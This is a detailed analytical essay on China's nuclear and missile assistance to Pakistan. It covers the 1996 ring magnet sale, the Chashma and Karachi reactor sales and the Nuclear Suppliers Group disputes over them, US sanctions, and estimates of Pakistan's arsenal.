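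*Chinese proliferation to Pakistan?* (1996), published in an anti-nuclear group's newsletter, Nuclear Monitor, presented the sale as a violation of the May agreement. The State Department said that it had not concluded that China had broken its promise, but it did not say publicly whether the transfer took place before 11 May or whether it violated the NPT. Even if the sale came before 11 May, that would only partly excuse China, because the equipment was reportedly due to arrive in early September, and Chinese technicians were in Pakistan that month preparing to install it. If so, China was assisting an uninspected facility four months after promising not to.

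In February 1998, Einhorn told a House committee that the United States knew of no Chinese transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's uninspected programme since the pledge (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*). This conflicts with the CIA director's June 1997 report to Congress, which Kan quotes as calling China the "principal supplier" for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. The published record does not explain the difference. Einhorn was asking Congress to approve nuclear trade with China, so he had a reason to choose the more favourable reading of uncertain intelligence.

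### A state firm acting alone, or deniable state policy

Einhorn made the best case that China's leaders had not known about the magnets. He told the senators that he did not rely only on the leaders' word. China's export system treated the magnets as ordinary commercial goods, and the United States had considerable evidence that state companies often exported such goods without asking Beijing. China also said that it had removed and punished the official in charge of the company. Einhorn thought it had done so because the publicity was embarrassing, so the punishment is weak evidence that the official had acted without permission. However, China's statement amounts to a private admission that the sale took place.

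Other parts of his testimony support the opposite view. He said that exports of specialised nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval, unlike exports of goods that also had civilian uses. Ring magnets can have civilian uses, but these had been made for centrifuges. CNEIC was also a nuclear trading company selling to the best-known laboratory in Pakistan's bomb programme, so its managers are very unlikely to have thought that the magnets were for civilian use. Lincy (2021), who runs the Wisconsin Project, argued in *Hearing on “China’s Nuclear Forces”* that the identities of buyer and seller left "no doubt" that the sale was a knowing contribution to Pakistan's nuclear effort. This argument is persuasive about the company, but it does not show that Li Peng's cabinet knew.

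Most likely, China's leaders did not know of this sale but had approved the relationship that made it routine. By Khan's account, Chinese and Pakistani engineers had worked together on centrifuges for 15 years with the approval of both governments, so Chinese nuclear companies may already have known what Kahuta needed. A manager with a small order from an old customer would have had little reason to consult a minister, and China's leaders could then have truthfully denied knowing about it. Einhorn came close to this view in his written statement, where he attributed China's support for Pakistan's bomb programme "in the 1980s and even beyond" to deliberate government decisions. No Chinese record of the magnet sale is public, so this explanation remains an inference.

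The furnace sale is harder to explain as a routine order. According to the leaked CIA report, it probably needed "senior-level government approval", and Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the furnace's destination. If so, some officials knew the sale was improper and were hiding it. But these claims come from press accounts of a single intelligence report, whereas the State Department confirmed the magnet transfer.

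### Export controls and the certification

If the magnets had gone to Pakistan because nobody in Beijing checked such orders, the remedy was a system of export controls. China built one over the next two years:

- In May 1997 the State Council ordered all government bodies and companies not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities, and it included exchanges of staff and information.
- In September 1997 it issued nuclear export regulations, with a control list that Einhorn called substantively identical to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list.
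- In October 1997 China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members that agree on which exports require safeguards.
- In June 1998 it issued regulations on goods with both nuclear and civilian uses.

At its first Zangger meeting, China also accepted that governments should be able to block the export of an unlisted item if it might help spread nuclear weapons. A government with that power could have stopped the ring magnet sale even though the magnets were not on the trigger list.

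China had a commercial reason to make these changes, because it wanted American reactor technology. Under the 1985 cooperation agreement, it could not buy that technology until a US president certified China's conduct. The two governments had been negotiating the conditions since early 1995, and the Americans went beyond what their law required by asking China to phase out its nuclear trade with Iran, although that trade was under safeguards and broke no treaty. China agreed, suspending the sale of two power reactors and cancelling a plant that would have made UF6. Lincy reports that China nevertheless appears to have given Iran a blueprint for such a plant.

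On 29 October 1997, the day he met President Jiang Zemin at the White House, Clinton announced that he would certify China. He signed the papers on 12 January 1998 and sent them to Congress for its thirty-day review. CNNC, whose subsidiary had sold the magnets, could now hope to buy American reactors.

Some members of Congress wanted to wait another year to see whether China kept its word. Others wanted China to stop exporting missile technology and chemical-weapon ingredients first. Einhorn replied that American officials had already watched China closely since May 1996, and that adding new conditions after it had met the old ones would discourage further concessions. He also argued that trade would give Washington more influence, because it could refuse or revoke export licences if China broke its promises. This argument was reasonable, but the influence was limited because China was already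 buying reactors from France, Russia and Canada, and Einhorn himself warned that it might turn to those suppliers if Congress delayed.

The pledge seems to have held better for equipment than for other kinds of help. Lincy, a critic of China's export record, testified in 2021 that Chinese state companies no longer supplied equipment for making fissile material without IAEA safeguards. But the US arms control agency reported contacts between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's weapons programme in 1998, and in November 2003 the CIA's director still could not rule them out. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in February 2004 that Chinese organisations remained involved with Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes, in some cases without their government's knowledge. Kan observed that this wording implied the government knew in other cases.

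## Chinese reactors at Chashma and Karachi and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The pledge of May 1996 still allowed China to build inspected reactors for Pakistan, and China has kept building them. China supplied all six power reactors that Pakistan now runs, and a seventh is under construction. Pakistan's only other power reactor, a small Canadian one at Karachi, has closed. According to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026), the six Chinese reactors produce about 17% of the country's electricity.

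China sold these reactors openly, so there is little doubt about what it supplied. The argument is over whether a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) may sell reactors to a country that keeps part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors.

| Reactor | Gross size | Date of deal | First power | IAEA safeguards agreement | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 325 MW | 1991 | 2000 | Approved June 1992, signed February 1993 | Partly Chinese |
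| Chashma 2 | 325 MW | May 2004 | 2011 | In force | Partly Chinese |
| Chashma 3 | 340 MW | Disputed: 2003 to 2009 | 2016 | Approved March 2011 | Chinese loans for about 80% of $1.9 billion (with Chashma 4) |
| Chashma 4 | 340 MW | As Chashma 3 | 2017 | As Chashma 3 | As Chashma 3 |
| Karachi 2 | 1,100 MW | 2013 | 2021 | Approved March 2017, in force May 2017 | Reportedly $6.5 billion in Chinese loans (with Karachi 3) |
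| Karachi 3 | 1,100 MW | 2013 | 2022 | As Karachi 2 | As Karachi 2 |
| Chashma 5 | 1,200 MW | June 2023 | Planned for September 2030 | Approved March 2026, signed September 2026 | $4.8 billion deal |

Chinese credit made much of this possible. Sharad Joshi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote in 2011 that soft loans would reportedly cover as much as 82% of the cost of Chashma 3 and 4, or nearly $1.6 billion. He thought Pakistan could not have considered the deal on ordinary terms.

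Chashma 5 will be the largest of the seven reactors. Pakistan's regulator licensed it on 26 December 2024, and workers poured the first concrete four days later. On 10 November 2026 they lifted the inner safety dome into place, which the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said was ahead of schedule. Even so, Pakistan is far behind its 2005 plan, which called for 8,800 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030. The six working reactors have a capacity of 3,530 megawatts, and Chashma 5 will bring the total to 4,730.

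China had committed to only two of the seven Chinese reactors at Chashma and Karachi before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Those two have a combined capacity of 650 megawatts. The other five, whose supply the United States considers inconsistent with the group's rules, total 4,080 megawatts.

### The 1992 rule and China's long refusal

American diplomats protested about the first reactor in January 1992. The State Department told them to welcome China's decision to join the NPT and then express regret that China had not made full-scope safeguards a condition of the sale. Wu Chengjiang, a Chinese official, replied that the NPT did not require such safeguards, that China needed the sale, and that the reactor would help Pakistan's economy, according to the National Security Archive.

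The NSG itself did not require full-scope safeguards until 3 April 1992, almost three months after that protest, according to *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, a 2013 analysis by the Indian defence think tank IDSA. China did not belong to the group, so it broke no commitment by supplying Chashma 1. The IAEA's *Agreement of 24 February 1993* records that the agency's board approved safeguards for the reactor in June 1992. Those safeguards were enough to satisfy the NPT.

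Some exporting countries were already applying the stricter standard. In January 1992 a Chinese buyer asked a German company to quote for cooling equipment for the Pakistani reactor. The company declined because the German government would not license the export without adequate safeguards. The buyer then said he also wanted the same item for a reactor to be built in China later in the decade, and the company agreed to quote. The record does not show whether he was telling the truth, and the company would have had difficulty checking.

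China stayed out of the NSG for another twelve years, largely because of the full-scope rule. The group's envoy, Pasi Patokallio, reported in 1996 that the Chinese had told him "in no uncertain terms" that they would not apply it. By 2000 they said that their export policy complied with the group's guidelines, including the full-scope principle. In 2001, however, Chinese ambassador Sha stressed that the rule could affect "existing and potential future cooperation" with Pakistan. The group's members therefore knew three years before China joined that it wanted to keep its Pakistani business.

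### What China disclosed in 2004

The NSG guidelines allow grandfathering, which means that a rule does not apply to deals the supplier made before the rule bound it. For a country that joined after April 1992, the full-scope requirement applies only to agreements made after it accepted the guidelines. The exemption covers "agreements or contracts", terms the group has never defined. When Chinese officials asked in 2002 how the exemption worked, the NSG's representatives told them that members had "differing views" on whether it applied in particular cases.

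This gap was serious because China and Pakistan had signed a broad nuclear cooperation agreement on 15 September 1986. Of the two articles IDSA quotes, one lists the "design, construction and operation" of power reactors among the fields of possible cooperation, and the other allows the supply of equipment and material. Neither mentions a particular reactor, and the agreement has no end date. China may therefore sell Pakistan reactors indefinitely if a general agreement counts, but the exemption ended with Chashma 2 if only a contract for a specific plant does.

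The phrase "agreements or contracts" supports China's position, since it suggests that an agreement need not be a contract. But this reading would greatly weaken the rule, because any supplier with an old cooperation treaty could ignore it.

American officials say that China itself settled which reactors it could supply to Pakistan when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal*, Horner's 2010 report for the magazine Arms Control Today, quotes a US official as saying that China had made "a declaration of existing projects" covering Chashma 1 and 2, and had declared no intention of building more there. Thomas Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, told the Senate in 2015 that members had agreed to exempt the plants China had already started, but had not agreed that this was "an open-ended clause", according to a Congressional Research Service report from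 that year.

In *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (2011), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, reports what he heard from people who were there in 2004. They said China told the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any more power reactors, and listed the goods it still owed under the old agreement.

By the official's account, China listed two projects and did not mention others, so it could say that it never gave up the rest. But if Hibbs's informants are right, China gave the group an assurance and later went back on it, although that assurance was a statement of intention, which is weaker than a promise.

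IDSA doubts that China would have agreed to stop. The NSG had been trying to recruit China for years, and China had repeatedly raised Pakistan in those talks. New members normally accept the guidelines before applying to join, but in January 2004 China told the IAEA only that it would follow them once admitted. IDSA's doubt deserves some weight, because an Indian institute has no obvious reason to help China's case. But IDSA is inferring this from China's interests, whereas the Americans and Hibbs's informants describe what Chinese diplomats said. The declaration is not public, so outsiders cannot check its wording.

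China committed itself to Chashma 2 in May 2004, and its membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group took effect on 10 June. Kan notes in *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* that the Bush administration supported China's application even though members of Congress were worried about the Pakistani reactors. The best time to get a written limit on reactor exports to Pakistan was before China joined, since any member could have held up its admission until it gave one.

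### The claim for Chashma 3 and 4

In March 2010 Hibbs visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing, where a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) displayed a panel listing its construction projects up to 2015. The list included two new reactors at Chashma. Until then, the only indications of these projects had been rumours and unconfirmed statements by Pakistani officials.

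That June, State Department spokesman Philip Crowley objected that the sale appeared to go beyond what the NSG had exempted in 2004 and would need a specific exemption approved by consensus, "as was done for India" (Express Tribune, *'Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG'*, 2010). Later that month, at the NSG's annual plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, the United States and several other members asked China to explain. Chinese officials replied only that all their current and future exports would follow the guidelines.

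China then changed its justification for the sale. In July 2010, Tellis wrote in *The China-Pakistan Nuclear "Deal"* that Chinese officials were privately relying on a contract from the 1980s, presumably the 1986 agreement. In September, the Chinese government publicly confirmed the sale and said it was based on a 2003 contract, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*.

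The 2003 claim looks stronger than the 1986 one because it refers to a recent deal that could have named particular reactors. But if China already had a contract for Chashma 3 and 4, it should have included them when it declared its existing projects to the group in 2004. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*, a 2016 report by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, similarly said that members had widely understood the exemption to cover only the two reactors whose sale was complete.

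Other evidence counts against a firm deal in 2003. Pakistani officials announced in April 2005 that China had agreed to supply two more reactors. But according to a leaked American cable from 2006, which Joshi cites, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official called reports of such a deal baseless and promised that China would honour its NSG obligations. The Congressional Research Service later dated the agreement on Chashma 3 and 4 to 2008, and Patil (2015), writing for the same Indian institute, dated it to 2009. The two governments may well have discussed further reactors in 2003, but a binding contract that year is hard to reconcile with the 2006 denial.

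The group returned to the subject at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, on 23 and 24 June 2011. Diplomats who attended told Dawn that the United States and European countries had expressed concern and asked for more information, and that the Chinese delegation had answered briefly that the 2004 exemption covered Chashma 3 and 4. One diplomat said that this was "as far as they feel they need to go". The public statement after the meeting did not mention Chashma. One diplomat suggested a compromise in which China would declare that these two reactors were the last for which it would claim the exemption, and called this "a price worth paying", but China made no such declaration.

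In 2013 a State Department official said that members had discussed the matter at "the last several" plenaries, which suggests they raised it again in 2012. Washington Free Beacon's *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement* quotes the official, who repeated the American objection almost word for word. By then Chashma 3 had been under construction for about two years.

### Why the group could not stop a member

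China avoided defeat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) by saying that the reactor sale was already exempt from the group's rules. If China had requested an exemption, any one of the other 45 members could have blocked it. Instead, critics of the sale needed the group to decide against it, and China could block that decision.

Asking would also have made China's position worse if the group had refused. According to *China and Pakistan's Nuclear Collusion*, a 2013 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, building the reactors after a refusal would have been a blatant violation. Without a refusal on record, China could keep some appearance of legality.

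China's opponents were not united. In June 2011, a week before the Noordwijk meeting, the German government answered a parliamentary question about whether it shared China's view. According to IDSA's rough translation, the government cited China's statement about the 2003 agreement and said that China was therefore not violating the guidelines. The answer may only have restated China's argument, but it did not reject it.

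The NSG had failed to settle a similar dispute before. Russia decided to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors under a separate exception, for transfers essential to safety. At a special plenary in late 2000, members could not agree on whether the danger had to be imminent or merely possible, and Russia sent the fuel. Dawn reports that the opposition was still strong enough for Russia to suspend supplies in 2004. If enough members care, they can therefore put pressure on a supplier without a formal ruling.

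They did not push as hard over Chashma. Joshi thinks Washington gave way mainly because it needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and that it may also have wanted China's vote for tougher sanctions on Iran. In March 2011 Robert Blake, the State Department's senior official for South Asia, called the new reactors inconsistent with China's commitments, but in the same remarks he stressed the need to support Pakistan's energy development. Expelling China was not a serious option either, because the group would have had much less authority without one of the largest suppliers.

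The IAEA's 35-member board, which included India, unanimously approved a safeguards agreement for Chashma 3 and 4 in March 2011, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors*. An IAEA official called it "only a technical agreement". Governments that disliked the sale had good reason to vote for safeguards, because a refusal would probably have left the reactors uninspected rather than prevented their construction.

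Still, the rule has stopped every member except China from selling Pakistan a power reactor since 1992. IDSA expected that China would also have to guarantee the fuel, because the guidelines bar the other major uranium suppliers from selling to Pakistan. China thus gained a customer that had no other supplier, and the members that followed the rule gave up those sales.

### India's exemption and the demand for equal treatment

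China and Pakistan's argument about fairness is much stronger than their argument about the wording of old agreements. Like Pakistan, India has never joined the NPT. It has tested nuclear weapons and keeps its military plants closed to inspectors. The NSG was formed in response to India's 1974 test. Yet in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the full-scope rule, and by 2010 the United States, Russia and France were preparing to sell it reactors.

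To Pakistan, the exemption for India made the rule seem to depend on friendship. India also had uninspected plants, so a rule applied without exception would have barred trade with it too. The NSG's procedure also treated the two countries unequally, because the United States could press other members to support India and could block Pakistan on its own. According to the *Wall Street Journal* article, China withheld its support for India until President George W. Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao. Pakistan asked Washington for a similar deal, but American officials repeatedly said that it was not eligible.

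While Congress was still considering the US-India nuclear deal, the Congressional Research Service had warned that the deal could prompt suppliers like China "to justify supplying" states like Pakistan.

The main reply is that India's suppliers had the NSG's permission and China did not. Ashley Tellis, who had helped to negotiate the Indian deal for the State Department, argued that the United States had debated its terms in public and then asked the NSG for a waiver, whereas China had concluded a secret agreement and was trying to bypass the group. He said that China should obtain an exemption before selling the reactors.

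In return, India agreed to put eight uninspected power reactors under IAEA safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and work towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistan could not match the offer on safeguards, because all its significant uninspected plants are military. A.Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology also gave other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group a reason, unrelated to Pakistan's alliances, to treat it differently.

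If the 2004 exemption covered only two reactors, Tellis's reply settles the legal question against China. It is a weaker answer to the complaint of unfairness, since Pakistan could not realistically expect a waiver. But China weakened that complaint by never testing whether the group would grant one. In 2008 it told the group that it accepted India's exemption on a principle of "non-discrimination". It could have withheld its consent until Pakistan received the same, but it gave way and has not formally proposed an exemption for Pakistan since. Joshi noticed this restraint and saw the reactor sale as a limited way of compensating an ally.

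The NSG may have been able to end Pakistan's blocking of talks on the fissile material treaty by offering it a waiver like India's. Pakistan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Zamir Akram, said in a 2011 interview that his country would join the talks if it had such a waiver. Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues proposed that the NSG allow trade with any country outside the NPT that met set criteria. This would have brought China's sales back within the group's procedures, but it would also have rewarded Pakistan for staying outside the NPT. The group did not take up the proposal.

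It is less clear that India's exemption caused the sale of Chashma 3 and 4. According to Rediff (2016), the Congressional Research Service wrote that China and Pakistan agreed on the reactors in 2008 "in response to" the Indian deal. IDSA objects that Pakistani officials announced them on 10 April 2005, three months before Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced an agreement that surprised even senior members of Congress. But when Pakistan wanted to finalise the plan in 2006, China preferred to wait and see whether India's exemption went through. The exemption probably made an existing plan much easier to defend.

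In a planning document quoted by IDSA, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) wrote that Chashma 3 and 4 would help to "unshackle" the country from the NSG's embargo and prompt other suppliers to follow China's example, but so far none has.

### Karachi 2 and 3 and Chashma 5

In February 2013 China reportedly signed a deal to supply a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, three times the size of any it had built in Pakistan. Early American reports placed it at Chashma. By October the plan was to build at Karachi, and India's foreign secretary, Sujatha Singh, called it "a matter of concern". India's deputy national security adviser responded more mildly, saying that every country was entitled to progress.

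The 2003 contract was little use for these reactors, since China had cited it for an expansion at Chashma. Patil reports that the two governments relied on the 1986 agreement instead. The NSG again failed to agree on whether the exemption applied, so China did not face the difficulty Joshi had predicted in 2011. Joshi had expected China to find it "extremely difficult" to argue that further reactors belonged to a deal made before 2004.

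Construction of Karachi 2 began in August 2015 and of Karachi 3 in May 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The safeguards agreement for both came into force only on 3 May 2017, as the IAEA (2017) announced. The delay is of limited concern because an unfuelled reactor contains no nuclear material to divert.

The Karachi reactors were the first exports of the Hualong One, CNNC's own design. In 2006, when the NSG could not have stopped such a sale, China told Pakistan that intellectual property rights prevented it from supplying 600-megawatt reactors, and Pakistan had to revise its plans around other sizes. With its own design, China depends less on permission from foreign companies.

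Chashma 5 is also a Hualong One. China does not seem to have given a separate public justification for it, and would not need one under its reading of the 1986 agreement.

In October 2024 the Congressional Research Service reported that the United States still regarded only the first two reactors as consistent with China's commitments to the NSG. However, no member appears to have objected publicly to Chashma 5 in 2025 or 2026, though some may have done so at the group's closed meetings.

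On 4 March 2026 the IAEA's board unanimously approved safeguards for Chashma 5. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the vote a sign of the world's "continued confidence" in Pakistan. That overstates the vote, which was about whether to inspect the reactor, not whether China had the right to sell it. Pakistan and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September, according to Pakistan Observer's *Responsible nuclear state* (2026).

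### Reactor paint and American export law

The United States used its own export law to punish a Chinese company over paint for Chashma 2, the reactor that the NSG had agreed to exempt.

China Nuclear Industry Huaxing Construction, a subcontractor on the plant, wanted an American epoxy paint, made by PPG Industries, that met the industry's standard for use in a reactor and its core. The paint was in the least restricted category of American exports, but PAEC, which owned the plant, was on a US government list of foreign organisations that could not receive such goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to China Nuclear Industry Huaxing Construction Co., Ltd* describes what happened next.

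In January 2006 Huaxing agreed to buy the paint from PPG's trading company in Shanghai, and PPG applied for an export licence. Huaxing planned to send the paint to Pakistan through Hong Kong, but PPG stopped the shipment in February, before it left the United States. Huaxing had already told the Shanghai company by fax that applications to export similar goods for the project had failed five times.

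Huaxing learned on 8 June that the government had turned PPG down. A week later, Huaxing and the Shanghai company met and agreed to get around the refusal by adding a Chinese distributor to the deal. The paint would appear to be going to a customer in China, and they would then send it on to Pakistan. Huaxing placed orders under this arrangement until March 2007. The German company that quoted for cooling equipment in 1992 had faced the same risk, since a Chinese buyer could name a Chinese reactor as the destination.

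Huaxing settled the case in 2012, agreeing to pay $1 million, set up a programme to comply with American export law, and hire outside auditors to check it twice. The bureau also barred the company from all dealings in American goods for five years, but suspended the ban as long as Huaxing kept to the terms. Huaxing also had to promise not to deny the charges in public.

American law could do this because it applies to American goods after they leave the country, and because Huaxing evidently valued its access to them. Enforcing it required no consensus, so China could not veto it. The law was also stricter than the NSG, whose members had accepted Chashma 2 in 2004. But it covered only the paint, and China did not need an American licence for the reactor itself. Chashma 2 had been producing electricity for more than a year when Huaxing settled.

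## What later Chinese supplies add to Pakistan's arsenal

The power reactors at Chashma and Karachi are the largest of China's later supplies, but analysts disagree about whether they help Pakistan's weapons programme. Chinese suppliers have also reportedly helped Pakistan produce plutonium and build missiles. How much each kind of help matters depends on what the arsenal lacks, and it does not seem to lack bomb material.

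### How large the arsenal is

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, the same as in 2023, and could have around 200 by the late 2020s. Earlier estimates collected by Mian put the total at 14 in 2000 and 120 in 2015, so the arsenal has grown by an average of about five warheads a year over the past decade. The EurAsian Times (2026) reported in June that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also counted 170 and found that Pakistan had added none in 2025. SIPRI's tables summarise work by the same authors, so its count does not independently confirm their estimate.

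Pakistan has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and official forecasts have been unreliable. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected Pakistan to have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020, about half the number that independent analysts later estimated for that year.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that Pakistan held about 5,300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and 580 kilograms of plutonium at the start of 2024. Kristensen and colleagues assume that a warhead takes 5 to 6 kilograms of plutonium or 15 to 18 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, less than the 25 kilograms of uranium implied by A.Q. Khan's account of the Chinese gift. On these assumptions, Pakistan could make 308 to 569 warheads if it used its entire stock of both materials. The range is wide mainly because outsiders know little about how much uranium Pakistan has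 enriched.

The uranium figure has risen suspiciously fast. Mian estimated about 4,000 kilograms at the start of 2021, and producing another 1,300 kilograms in three years would have taken more than 80,000 SWU a year. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Koch and Topping, 1997) puts the capacity of the Kahuta plant at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU. Pakistan has probably expanded its enrichment capacity since then, but much of the rise may reflect a revised estimate. Even 4,000 kilograms would be enough for more than 220 warheads at 18 kilograms each, without any plutonium.

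Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Pakistan produces enough fissile material for 14 to 27 warheads a year but builds only 5 to 10. They think it keeps some material in reserve and lacks the launchers for several hundred warheads. If they are right, Chinese help with missiles now matters more to the size of the arsenal than further help with uranium or plutonium would.

### Plutonium from Khushab

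Plutonium still matters for the kind of warhead Pakistan can build, because its cruise missiles and the Nasr, its short-range battlefield missile, need small, light warheads.

All of Pakistan's known military plutonium comes from four reactors at Khushab, which inspectors cannot visit. The first started in 1997–98 and the others between about 2010 and 2015. By the start of 2024 they had run for a combined 60 years or so, so a stock of 580 kilograms averages about 10 kilograms per reactor per year, enough for nearly two warheads.

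The reports of Chinese help date from the 1990s and concern the first reactor. Koch and Topping wrote that Pakistan was building it with "clandestine Chinese assistance", citing a Washington Post article of April 1995. They also mentioned an allegation that CNNC had sold Pakistan 40 tonnes of heavy water, which the reactor needed. Pakistan's own plant at Multan could reportedly make 13 tonnes a year, so the sale would have saved about three years of production. But the allegation came from All India Radio, the state broadcaster of Pakistan's main enemy, and deserves little weight without other support.

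In his letter to his wife, Khan also credited China with helping to build a plutonium reactor, but he was not a direct witness because the reactor belonged to PAEC, his laboratory's rival. The Washington Post also linked the furnace and diagnostic equipment of 1996 to Khushab. American officials were more guarded in public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US arms control agency wrote in its annual report for 1995 that China "may have continued to assist" Pakistan's uninspected nuclear programme after joining the NPT. The quoted passage does not name Khushab.

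China probably helped with the first reactor, because a Pakistani insider and American officials speaking to the press both said so. None of them described the help in enough detail to show whether Pakistan depended on it. If the four reactors have been equally productive, the first had made about 250 kilograms of plutonium by 2024, enough for 40 to 50 warheads. Chinese help with this reactor could have added at most that much, and only if Pakistan could not have built it alone. Any such help after March 1992 would have broken Article I of the NPT.

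The evidence about reprocessing is thinner. In April 1996 the Washington Times reported that some American intelligence officials believed Pakistan was finishing the French reprocessing plant at Chashma, either alone or with Chinese help. Koch and Topping suggested that observers of Chinese activity there could have confused the reprocessing plant with a plant for making fresh reactor fuel. China's contract for the first Chashma power reactor required it to supply the fuel plant, which would be under IAEA safeguards.

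The Chashma reprocessing plant added little to Pakistan's plutonium stock for many years. Pakistan reprocessed the Khushab fuel at Rawalpindi, where two smaller plants can each handle 10 to 20 tonnes a year. France had designed the Chashma plant to handle 100 tonnes a year, and according to Mian, satellite images from January 2015 suggested that it might be complete. Ten years later, Kristensen and colleagues still could not tell whether it was operating.

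### The M-11 missiles

China's best-documented contribution to Pakistan's means of delivering nuclear weapons is the M-11, a truck-carried ballistic missile. Because it uses solid fuel, crews don't have to pump propellant into it before launch, when it is easiest to attack.

The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an exporters' group that China follows but has not joined, restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The first press report of the sale, in April 1991, gave the M-11 a range of about 290 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre threshold. But a missile flies farther with a lighter load, and the United States judged the M-11 by how far it could carry exactly 500 kilograms. The device in Libya's Chinese drawings weighed about 450 kilograms, so the M-11 could probably have carried a similar device, though the casing that protects a warhead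 on re-entry would have added weight.

The Congressional Research Service traced the dispute through two rounds of sanctions. In spring 1991, American intelligence spotted M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan. That June, the first Bush administration stopped exports to China of fast computers, satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, and missile technology. The measures affected the state companies China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launched the satellites, and China Precision Machinery Import and Export Corporation, which sold missiles abroad.

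In November 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, announced in Beijing that China intended to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines. No Chinese official joined him in the announcement, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider" observing them. China sent a written commitment in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions in March. By December newspapers were reporting that American analysts had seen perhaps two dozen M-11 missiles in Pakistan.

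The Clinton administration imposed sanctions again on 24 August 1993, on eleven Chinese organisations and Pakistan's Ministry of Defence. China threatened to abandon its commitment to the guidelines. The American satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta, which wanted to keep selling to China, lobbied against the export ban. In October 1994 China agreed in a joint statement not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms 300 kilometres, which settled the argument over the M-11's range. The United States lifted the sanctions the next month. The new promise did not mention missile technology, although the United States had imposed both rounds of sanctions over transfers of that technology.

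Both sets of sanctions were based on a finding that China had sent components, because American law required much harsher penalties for complete missiles. Yet by July 1995 most US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 complete M-11s were stored in crates at Sargodha air base. Their evidence came from intercepted messages, human sources and satellite photographs of the crates, but they had no photograph of a missile outside one. A year later the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the agencies, had reportedly concluded that Pakistan had deployed the missiles. China and Pakistan both denied any transfer of M-11s.

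The administration had a strong commercial reason to insist on a photograph, just as it had a commercial reason to be cautious in the ring magnet case. The reported payments favour the intelligence agencies' view because they are large for spare parts. According to a leaked account, Pakistan had paid $83 million by late 1992 under a 1988 contract for missiles, launchers and supporting equipment, and agreed in August 1994 to pay $15 million more.

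Later American accounts drop the distinction. Lincy, citing a 1999 conference report from the National Intelligence Council, states as fact that China Precision Machinery sold Pakistan the missile. CRS now writes without qualification that China exported missiles to Pakistan. The transfer of whole missiles is well supported, but the figure of about 30 still comes from leaked intelligence. No treaty forbade the sale, but China broke its commitment to the United States if it shipped anything covered by the guidelines after that commitment took effect in March 1992. The 1993 sanctions were for equipment that reportedly arrived in November 1992.

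China's reported help with a missile factory may have mattered more than the missiles themselves. In August 1996 the Washington Post wrote that American intelligence agencies agreed China was giving Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile plant near Rawalpindi, but disagreed about whether the plant would make whole M-11s or only major parts. China's Foreign Ministry called the report "entirely groundless". Pakistan's foreign minister also denied it, but said his country reserved the right to develop anything it needed for its defence.

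Pakistan now builds solid-fuel missiles at its own complex west of Islamabad. One of them, the Ghaznavi, has a declared range of 290 kilometres, the same range that early reports gave for the M-11. This is weak evidence of a common design, because 290 kilometres is a convenient figure to declare for any missile close to the 300-kilometre limit.

Pakistan has also obtained delivery systems from countries besides China. Its Ghauri missile is based on North Korea's Nodong, and the aircraft most likely to carry its nuclear bombs are French-designed Mirages. The JF-17, a fighter Pakistan produces jointly with China, may replace the Mirages. Pakistan has acquired more than 100 JF-17s, and in March 2023 one appeared at a parade rehearsal carrying what looked like a nuclear-capable cruise missile. Kristensen and colleagues still consider the aircraft's nuclear role uncertain.

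### Chinese suppliers since 2023

According to CRS, official US reports indicate that the Chinese government has stopped taking part directly in nuclear proliferation and transfers of complete missiles, but that companies and individuals in China still sell equipment. The United States has acted against Chinese suppliers to Pakistan four times since October 2023.

| Date | Chinese targets | What they reportedly supplied |
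|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2023 | Three companies | Items usable in ballistic missiles |
| 19 April 2024 | Three companies | Welding, inspection and rocket-motor test equipment |
| 12 September 2024 | A research institute, three companies and one person | Test equipment for large rocket motors (the institute); unspecified missile work (the others) |
| 28 March 2025 | One trading company | Unspecified help to uninspected nuclear work |

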